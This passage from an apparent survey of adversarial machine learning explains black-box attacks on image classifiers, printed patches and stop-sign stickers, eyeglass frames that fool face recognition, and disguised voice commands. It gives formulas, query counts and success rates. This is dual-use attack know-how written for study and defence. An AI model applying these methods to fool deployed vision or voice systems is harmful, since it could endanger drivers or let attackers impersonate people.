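In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that a model which withstands a weak implementation of an attack may still be easy to fool. The top-ranked attacks took smaller steps as they went on, and nearly all of them used only the gradient's direction, not its length. None scored 100%, so even the best attack missed some perturbations that another one found.

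## Attacking an image classifier without seeing inside it

A gradient attack needs the model's weights, and companies that sell image recognition over the internet usually keep theirs private. A customer uploads a picture and gets back labels, sometimes with scores. An attacker with only this access can compute gradients on a different model and rely on the resulting picture to fool the target too (called transfer), or submit many slightly different pictures and work out from the results which changes bring the target closer to a mistake.

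### Training a substitute on the target's answers

In the transfer experiments of 2013, the second network learned from tens of thousands of labelled images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can start with about a hundred and use the target classifier to label more.

Their attacker sees only the top label for each picture. The attacker submits a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten of each digit, and trains a substitute network on the labels that come back. Each picture x then yields a new one:

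x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F(x))

Here F is the substitute's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is a small step, usually 0.1. The target labels the new pictures, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the cycle repeats. The set of pictures doubles each round, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds. The new pictures lie in directions where the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the attacker learns more from their labels about where the target's boundaries are. Substitutes trained on randomly chosen points learned nothing useful.

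The team tested the method on three commercial services that train a model on a customer's data and keep the model's structure and weights hidden. They uploaded MNIST to each service, built a substitute for the resulting model, and used the substitute to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. The model at MetaMind, a deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits. It misclassified 78.72% when the substitute started from digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. With substitutes built using 800 queries, the attack caused Amazon's model to misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%.

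These rates are high partly because the task was easy. Any wrong digit counted as a success, and each pixel could change by almost a third of the brightness range. The Amazon and Google models also misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. Amazon's documentation described its model as a form of logistic regression, which classifies by weighted sums and is therefore easy to attack. On a network the team had trained to distinguish 43 traffic signs, the rate at the same ε was 64% to 69%.

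A substitute does not have to be very accurate. The two used against MetaMind classified 81% and 67% of unaltered test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's own model. In the traffic-sign test, the least accurate of three substitutes produced examples that transferred at least as well as the others'.

### Attacking several models at once

For ordinary photographs, an attacker can download networks already trained on ImageNet. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested transfer among five such networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made against one network transferred well, and the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted examples hardly transferred. Another network gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time, and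 larger perturbations did not help.

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a picture which fools several models is more likely to fool one more. They therefore minimised

−log( (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4 )

where each p is the probability that one of four known networks gives to the target label. They then tried the picture on the fifth network. The chosen label now carried over for 11% of pictures when the fifth network was GoogLeNet, 24% for VGG-16, and 38% to 46% for three versions of ResNet. The ResNet figures are flattering, since two of the four known networks were then close relatives of the target. The perturbations were also large, typically about 30 of the 255 brightness levels.

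The team sent the same pictures to Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. They had not used Clarifai's answers to make the pictures. Of the targeted pictures made with four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to their content, and 18% received labels close to the target. With one network, the figures were 57% and 2%. For a picture of a pug with the target "sea lion", Clarifai returned "sea seal", "ocean" and "head". Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge by eye which labels were close to the target.

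These experiments also complicate Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation of transfer, which was that different models learn similar weights and so can be fooled by changes in the same directions. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles. But in the plane they plotted through one photograph of a fish, the boundaries around the correct label had similar shapes in all five networks. If that is typical, a large enough change that takes an image outside one network's boundary also takes it outside the others'.

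### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure its slope directly. Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.50, 0.20), and the service gives "gibbon" a probability of 0.300. The attacker moves one pixel at a time by 0.01 in each direction:

| Image submitted | Probability of "gibbon" |
|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.20) | 0.306 |
| (0.49, 0.20) | 0.294 |
| (0.50, 0.21) | 0.296 |
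| (0.50, 0.19) | 0.304 |

The slope for the first pixel is (0.306 − 0.294) / 0.02 = 0.6, and for the second it is (0.296 − 0.304) / 0.02 = −0.4. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by 0.05 each should therefore raise the probability to about 0.35. This is a finite-difference estimate, and in general it reads

slope for pixel i ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where h is the small step and eᵢ means that only pixel i moves.

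Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass, while estimating it this way takes two queries per pixel value. One gradient therefore takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 536,406 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. An attack with 20 steps on the colour image would need more than ten million queries.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the approach workable by estimating the slope for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updating those before choosing more. Their attack is a version of Carlini and Wagner's. For large images, it searches for a noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. It can later switch to finer patterns and concentrate on the parts of the image that have changed most.

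On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded in every untargeted attack and in about 97% to 99% of targeted ones, with perturbations nearly as small as those of the white-box attack it was adapted from. It fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of photographs within 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries per photograph, with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box attack's. Chen and colleagues reported only one targeted attack at this scale, which aimed to have a bagel classified as a grand piano. They ran it for 20,000 rounds, or about five million queries, and it succeeded roughly three-quarters of the way through.

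Chen and colleagues also ran the substitute attack for comparison, and it did much worse than in the tests on commercial services. It fooled their MNIST network in at most 40.6% of untargeted attempts and 26.7% of targeted ones. They were attacking a different classifier and promoting a rival method, but the gap suggests that the success rates against Amazon and Google do not apply to every digit classifier.

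### Sampling random directions

The attacker can also change all the pixels at once. In the two-pixel example, adding 0.01 times (1, −1) to the original image gives a probability of 0.310, and subtracting it gives 0.290, so the slope in that direction is 1. Doing the same with (1, 1) gives 0.302 and 0.298, a slope of 0.2. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging the results gives (0.6, −0.4), the same gradient as before.

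With two pixels this saves no queries, but on a large image a few dozen random directions give a rough estimate of the gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used 50 samples to estimate each gradient and passed the signs of the estimate to projected gradient descent. Most of the signs are little better than guesses, but over 268,203 values their slight advantage adds up, just as many tiny changes do in the linear argument.

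"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" (2018) tested targeted attacks on Inception v3, limiting the change to each pixel to ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and varied how much of the classifier's output the attacker could see. When the attacker could see every class probability, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. The paper estimates that this is 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO needs, but the two attacks limit different norms and the paper didn't compare them directly.

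Many services return scores only for the top few labels, which may not include the target class. To get around this, Ilyas and colleagues began with a photograph of the target class and gradually changed it towards the picture they wanted to disguise, keeping the target label among those returned throughout. When the service returned only the top label and its score, the attack worked for 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

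If the service returns no scores, the attacker can estimate one by adding slight random noise to the picture 50 times and counting how often the service still returns the target label. A picture well inside the target's region keeps that label more often than one near the edge. Each score now takes 50 queries, which accounts for most of the rise to a median of 2.7 million queries. The attack had a 90% success rate on 100 images.

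The price of queries matters to a real attacker. At the time, Clarifai's nudity detector cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. At that rate, 11,550 queries cost about $28 and 2.7 million cost about $6,500.

The team also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a service whose full list of labels they did not know. They started with a photograph of a dog and changed it until it looked like a group of skiers, but Google still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The perturbation limit was 0.1, twice that of the other tests, and they showed only one example. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 20,000 queries.

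### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's top label and estimates no gradient. It starts from a picture whose label already differs from the original's. This can be random noise or, for a targeted attack, any photograph of the target class. At each step, the attack tries a small random move that keeps the same distance from the original, then a small move towards it. It keeps a move only if the label stays wrong. The picture therefore moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels while getting closer to the original. The attack adjusts its step size so that about half the sideways moves succeed, which indicates that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

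On ResNet-50, the final perturbations were smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings and slightly larger than DeepFool's. The walk took about 1.2 million queries per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many backward ones. Many of the walk's queries went into the last small improvements. In one targeted example, a picture that began as a Dalmatian clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

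Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most pictures needed a mean squared change at least 10,000 times as large, which left slightly noticeable noise in some. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it also works on defences that only hide gradients (see the section on broken defences).

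The table compares the methods. The tasks differ, so the success rates do not rank them.

| Method | Output needed | Task | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model | Top label | Untargeted, digits (Amazon, Google) | 800 in total | 96.19%, 88.94% |
| Four known models | None | Targeted, photographs (Clarifai) | None | 18% close to target |
| ZOO | All probabilities | Untargeted, ImageNet | Up to 384,000 per image | 88.9% |
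| Random directions | All probabilities | Targeted, ImageNet | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Random directions | Top label and score | Targeted, ImageNet | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Random directions | Top label | Targeted, ImageNet | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Untargeted, ImageNet | About 1.2 million (mean) | Label wrong from the start; queries shrink the change |

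Later work combined transfer with queries and needed far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 known models against Google Cloud Vision and changed the top label of 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. No pixel value changed by more than 12 of the 255 brightness levels. Any new top label counted as a success, even one close in meaning to the old one.

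### How well transfer works in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common conditions. They used 1,000 images, limited the perturbations to 16 brightness levels, and in most tests computed them on a ResNet-50. They then tried the altered images on five defences and seven other ordinary networks. Four of these networks were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

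Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images but the other ordinary networks on only 8% to 37%. The one-step method transferred better to most of them, because many small steps fit the perturbation too closely to one model. Newer attacks avoid this by averaging gradients over nearby points or over altered copies of the image. The best of them, OPS, also varies the known model at random and fooled the seven other networks on 91% to 99% of images.

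Some defences lowered these rates more than others. OPS still fooled one defence on 98% of images, but it fooled a network trained on adversarial examples on only 61%. The weakest attacks fooled that network on about 40%, so it would probably have misclassified many of the 61% without any attack.

Targeted transfer remains harder. The four-model method from 2016 made each of the vision transformers give the chosen label on fewer than 1% of images, though its original tests had allowed much larger changes. L2T, an attack built for untargeted use that learns which image alterations to combine, had the best average in the targeted tests. Its success rate was 42% to 94% on the seven ordinary networks, but under 3% on four of the five defences.

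Wang and colleagues also found that several methods published as improvements did not improve on earlier ones. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using those of nearby points, averaged 52.7% across all the models in the untargeted tests. Two later gradient methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which researchers left out strong earlier methods or compared attacks of different kinds that an attacker could combine. Some studies tested perturbed images without first saving them as ordinary image files, which would have rounded the pixel values. Many of the newer attacks also use far more computation than the ones they outperform.

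## Printed pictures, stickers and objects that fool a camera

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sets every pixel of the image file that the classifier receives. Someone who wants to fool a security camera or a car can change only the scene in front of the lens, and can't control how the camera turns that scene into pixels.

### What a camera does to a perturbation

Printing alone can introduce errors much larger than a small perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) altered photographs of faces so that a recognition network misidentified them, changing each face pixel by an average of only 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel.

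Distance removes fine detail. Suppose a road sign fills 200 by 200 pixels from nearby and 20 by 20 from further away. Each pixel in the distant image is roughly the average of a 10 by 10 block in the nearby one, so a pattern that alternates between +ε and −ε inside the block averages out to zero. Blur has a similar effect. Changing the angle squeezes the pattern and moves it onto different pixels, and changing the light makes all the values larger or smaller. The background also changes, and the attacker can't control it by painting the sign.

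### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested how often ordinary digital attacks still work after being printed and photographed. They printed altered and unaltered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each page let a program crop and straighten the pictures before Inception v3 classified them. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. The table gives the network's accuracy at ε = 16, and the share of successful adversarial examples that stopped fooling the network once printed and photographed.

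| Attack | Altered image file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The iterative attack that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues argue that this is because iterative attacks rely on subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The attack did even worse when they used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. After being printed and photographed, 60% of those images no longer fooled the network.

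They also applied single distortions by computer. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of iterative ones. The printed pictures also fooled a phone app that ran a different model, although the team only demonstrated this and did not measure it. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the method seems to work only when the print is right in front of the camera and the conditions vary little.

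Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the printer or the camera, and expected attacks that accounted for them to work better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone, and calculated the loss from the classifier's predictions on the photographed prints. Printing was the main obstacle, but this method reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, with perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels.

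### Spectacle frames

Sharif and colleagues confined the perturbation to a pair of spectacle frames, which cover about 6.5% of a face image, and let the colours there change as much as necessary. They attacked two face-recognition networks whose weights they knew, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. To impersonate person t, they minimised

sum of loss(x + δ, t) over many photographs x of the wearer + c₁ · TV(δ) + c₂ · NPS(δ)

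The search uses many photographs at once to find colours that work across small changes of pose and expression. The team also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses slip.

TV stands for total variation. For each pixel, it squares the differences from the neighbours below and to the right, adds the squares, and takes the square root. The sum of these values over all pixels is small for smooth patches of colour, which a camera captures more accurately than speckle.

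The non-printability score (NPS) of a pixel is the product of the distances from its colour to every colour the printer can produce. If a printer could make only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0 and a pixel of 1.0 would score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The team printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. They also recorded which colour the printer produced for each one requested, and corrected for the difference.

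Printing a pair of glasses frames cost about $0.22, and calculating the colours could take over four hours on a laptop. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. When they only wanted to avoid recognition, they succeeded in 97% to 100% of photographs in all but one case. Against one network, one wearer needed larger frames and succeeded in 80% of photographs with them.

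The success of impersonation depended heavily on the target. Four of six attempts worked in 88% to 100% of photographs, including one in which the network identified a man as the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two, targeting Clive Owen and Colin Powell, worked in about 16%. A real system might accept a match only above a confidence threshold. With thresholds that still accepted about 92% of genuine users, the eyeglass frames for impersonating Jovovich worked in 48% of photographs, and those for Owen and Powell never worked.

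### The objection that cars move

A road sign's appearance changes far more for an approaching car than a face's does for a camera at a fixed distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that physical attacks on cars are therefore largely harmless, because the car photographs a sign many times as it approaches and a perturbation that works from one distance will fail from others. A majority vote over the frames would still identify the sign correctly.

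They tested this on YOLO, an object detector (a program that finds and labels the objects in a scene). They altered pictures of stop signs with standard digital attacks at a large ε of 51 levels, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with the iterative attack. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference. When they drove a car towards larger printed signs, YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest.

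The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector also missed most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. Another test gave the opposite result. Signs altered with the one-step method to fool a classifier were harder for YOLO to detect from 1.5 metres than from 0.5, probably because the pattern was coarser. None of the attacks had been designed to work from several distances, and the team asked whether one could be built.

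### Expectation over transformation and the turtle

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker lists the changes that the picture may undergo, such as rotation or dimming, and looks for one picture x′ that gets the target label t after as many of them as possible. If r is a transformation drawn at random from the list, the attacker maximises

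average over r of [ log P(t | r(x′)) − λ · distance( r(x′), r(x) ) ]

P(t | r(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the target after the transformation. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. It measures distance after the transformation, in a colour space where equal distances look to people like about equal differences in colour.

For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, (0.5, 0.5), and a classifier has two classes. For pixels (a, b), the target class's logit exceeds the true class's logit by 40a − 20b − 10.5. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.1 and expects three views: the picture as it is, upside down (which swaps the pixels), and dimmed to 90% brightness. The table shows the target class's probability in each view.

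| Picture | As it is | Upside down | Dimmed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.5, 0.5) | 38% | 38% | 18% | 31% |
| Ordinary attack (0.6, 0.4) | 99.6% | 0.2% | 98% | 66% |
| Both pixels brighter (0.6, 0.6) | 82% | 82% | 57% | 74% |

An ordinary attack is optimised for only the first view and gives (0.6, 0.4), which fails completely when someone turns the picture over. Averaging over the views gives (0.6, 0.6), which lowers confidence in the first view somewhat but produces the target label in all three. The logarithm strengthens this preference because it heavily penalises probabilities near zero. The average logarithm is −2.2 for the ordinary attack and −0.3 for the alternative.

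Real transformations combine in endless ways, so at each step the attacker draws a random batch of them, computes the gradient through both the classifier and each transformation, averages the results and adjusts the picture. Researchers later used the same method against randomised defences and also adapted it to sound played through a loudspeaker.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that Inception v3 would give each one a randomly chosen target label despite rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, noise and changes of brightness. They tested each altered picture under 1,000 random transformations, and Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average.

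For solid objects, the attacker changes the surface colouring, and the transformation draws the object from a random viewpoint. With the viewpoint fixed, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. In simulation, the attack succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across 200 combinations of object and target, though some combinations did much worse.

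The team then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. Their printer reproduced colours badly, so they added random colour errors to the transformations. They photographed each object 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

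This settles the question about angles, at least for someone who knows the classifier's weights. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the farthest simulated camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change.

### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. They designed a round sticker that an attacker can place in any scene. They chose its pattern to maximise the average log-probability of the target label over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else the camera will see. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker beside the banana, it labelled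 the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues also trained patches on four ImageNet networks and tested them on a fifth. These patches had to be larger than those made for a known network, but they worked much better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. The printed patch had some effect on another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

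They explain that an image classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most conspicuous one. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected that a program that labels each object separately would report both a toaster and the banana.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered real stop signs so that a classifier would read them as speed limits. They minimised

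λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(M · δ) + average of loss( xᵢ + rᵢ(M · δ), t )

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation on the sign. Each xᵢ is an image of a stop sign, and rᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match it. Unlike Athalye and colleagues, the team used photographs taken from real distances and angles as well as simulated changes, because a simulation may miss some physical effects. To choose where the stickers would go, they first let the attack alter the entire sign, with a penalty that favours few changes, and looked at where the changes were concentrated. They then shaped the mask to resemble graffiti.

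They trained two classifiers, one on 17 kinds of American sign (LISA-CNN) and one mostly on German signs (GTSRB-CNN). The parked tests used 15 combinations of angle and distance, from 1.5 to 12 metres. In the drive-by tests, a car approached from about 75 metres at up to 32 km/h, and the team classified every tenth video frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the chosen speed limit.

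| Change to the sign | Classifier | Parked | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a faint pattern over the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white rectangles | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangles | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A majority vote over the frames would not have helped these classifiers. But the researchers had cut the sign out of each image by hand. When they used random crops that contained most of the sign, the rectangles made LISA-CNN give the chosen label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%.

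Later variants need less tailoring to one object. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses plain black or white stickers in the same position on every kind of street sign, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of on the objects.

### Finding a sign in a scene

Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They pointed out that fooling a sign classifier is no threat in itself, because cars don't receive cropped pictures of signs. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

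They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own box around each object, never quite accurately, so the pattern lands in a different place each time. It can also use the sign's surroundings. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate them. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, not for either detector, so the attack may have failed only because it did not transfer to other models.

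Both sides soon produced attacks designed for detectors. The sticker team's *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) describes a stop sign that YOLO v2 detected only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The same month, Lu, Sibai and Fabry's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported physical objects that fooled detectors, but only with large perturbations. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the stickers made YOLO v2 miss the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) used expectation over transformation to make Faster R-CNN mistake stop signs for chosen objects in drive-by tests.

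Lu and colleagues were right that the 2017 stickers did not threaten standard detectors, but the protection they hoped for did not last once attackers targeted detectors directly.

### Tests on commercial cars

An attacker can't inspect a carmaker's sign-recognition system, so they normally have to design the sticker on another model and hope that it also fools the carmaker's. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs made this way consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

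Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 or 2024, each made by one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the 2018 stickers, and used two public detectors to generate each one. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination.

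Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, though each succeeded in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, and none of the attacks hid the speed-limit sign from that car. In the original papers, the same attacks had transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average. One of the attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, which is harder than winning the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had imagined. If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches of road, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is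 0.5⁵, or about 3%. By similar calculations, the 2018 stickers' success rate against the detector they were designed for falls from 56.8% to 6.6%.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. The calculation also treats the stretches as independent, although a sticker that works at one distance may well be more likely to work at the next. The attacks probably failed in large part because adversarial examples do not transfer reliably to an unknown model, even as image files.

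The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to register a sign that isn't there, because the attack only has to work once. With the same 50% chance in each of five stretches, it succeeds 97% of the time. For one published attack of this kind, Wang and colleagues calculated a success rate of 87.6% against a known detector and an average of 64.2% against six others. They did not test fake signs on the four cars.

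## Voice commands disguised as noise

In 2015 the voice assistants on most phones carried out commands from anyone who spoke near them. An attacker could play a recorded command, but the owner would hear it and could cancel it. Researchers therefore looked for sounds that a phone would recognize as speech but its owner would dismiss as noise.

### Turning speech into coefficients and back

Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues presented the first such attack in *Cocaine Noodles* (2015). The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistakes for "OK Google". In their main scenario, a loudspeaker in a lift plays a burst of noise that makes a passenger's phone text a premium-rate number or open a web page that installs malware. The noise has to be audible, or the recogniser would filter it out.

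The attacker computes the MFCCs of an ordinary recording and rebuilds a sound from them. The same method later produced the distorted "OK Google" in the first section. The MFCCs leave out much of the original recording. The mel bands keep only the total energy of neighbouring frequencies, so energies of 9 and 1 give the same result as 5 and 5. The calculation also drops the phase of each frequency, which describes how its wave lines up in time with the others. Rebuilding the sound fills these gaps with noise.

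Vaidya and colleagues adjusted the length of each frame, the time between frames, the number of bands and the number of coefficients, and submitted the results to Google's recogniser to find out how much acoustic detail they could remove before it failed. Two of the researchers then listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105, and online workers helped them narrow these down to the least intelligible. Every command in the final set worked with a Samsung phone 30 cm from the loudspeakers in a quiet room.

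More than 95% of the workers transcribed the undistorted "OK Google" perfectly. For the distorted version, they wrote phrases like "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "Her evil heart". The median transcription was no closer to the phrase, measured in phonemes, than a blank answer. Longer commands gave listeners more clues. Many wrote down the whole phone number from a command to send a text, though its digits were just 1 to 9 followed by 0. They also recognised "facebook.com" more often than the less popular "xkcd.com".

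### The black-box attack on Google's recogniser

Carlini and colleagues, a team that included all four of these researchers, repeated the attack in 2016 under harder conditions. The attacker only has to guess that the recogniser uses something like MFCCs, and then works through a loop:

1. Record the command or produce it with a text-to-speech program.
2. Convert it to coefficients and back.
3. Play the result to the recogniser. If the recogniser gets it wrong, choose settings that keep more detail and return to step 2.
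4. Listen to the result. If a person can understand it, choose settings that keep less detail and return to step 2.
5. Use the sound that passes both tests.

All of this happens before the attack, so the victim notices none of it.

The team played three commands about three metres from an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4, both running Google's recogniser. Ceiling loudspeakers added recorded noise from a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and an applauding audience. The table shows how often the phones recognised each command and how often online workers understood it.

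| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

The distortion made only "OK Google" much harder for people to understand without also making it harder for the phones. That phrase just wakes the assistant, so a real attack also needs a command that does something, and the other two commands each failed more than half the time. With little background noise, the phones often recognised the distorted commands at least 80% of the time. The phones recognised no speech from more than 3.5 metres away, or when it was less than 5 dB louder than the noise.

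The figures for human listeners depend on how understanding is measured. Four of the researchers judged whether each transcription had the same meaning as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard. Each transcription contributes four judgements to the percentages, which come from only 65 to 111 transcriptions per distorted command. The team also counted how many workers got at least half the phonemes right. By that measure, 47% understood the distorted "turn on airplane mode", about twice the percentage in the table.

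In other respects the test was harder for the attacker than real life would be. The workers knew they were listening to speech, could replay it, and earned an extra $0.20 for each correct transcription. A phone's owner would probably hear the sound once, while thinking about something else.

### Why "Call 911" stayed intelligible

People understood the distorted "Call 911" slightly more often than the normal version. The researchers had chosen the distorted version because they believed it was unintelligible. They attribute their misjudgment to priming, in which knowing what a recording says affects what a listener hears. An attacker always knows the command, so cannot reliably judge in step 4 whether a stranger would understand it.

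Psychologists have measured this effect. In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013) played distorted words to 19 people, who rated how clear each one sounded. A word sounded clearer when the listener had just read it on a screen, even when it was too distorted for anyone to identify without the text. The benefit was smaller when the text appeared only after the sound. In *Prior exposure to speech rapidly modulates cortical processing of high-level linguistic structure*, Meng, Li Hegner and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to type out distorted sentences. Participants got more words right if they had just heard a clear version of the same sentence than if they had heard a different one.

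The "Call 911" mistake is slightly puzzling given these results. Priming makes a known phrase sound clearer, so it should have led the researchers to reject good candidates rather than accept a bad one. Perhaps they could make out the words, thought this was only because they already knew them, and wrongly assumed that others would hear nothing. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that the American workers were primed, because "call 911" is a familiar phrase in the United States. They propose testing candidates on new listeners over several rounds. An attacker could easily do this, so the 94% is due more to a badly chosen recording than to a limit of the method.

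### The white-box attack on CMU Sphinx

For their second attack, Carlini and colleagues used their full knowledge of the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx. They first used gradient descent to find a sound with the same coefficients as a normal recording, but the results were no better than those of the black-box attack.

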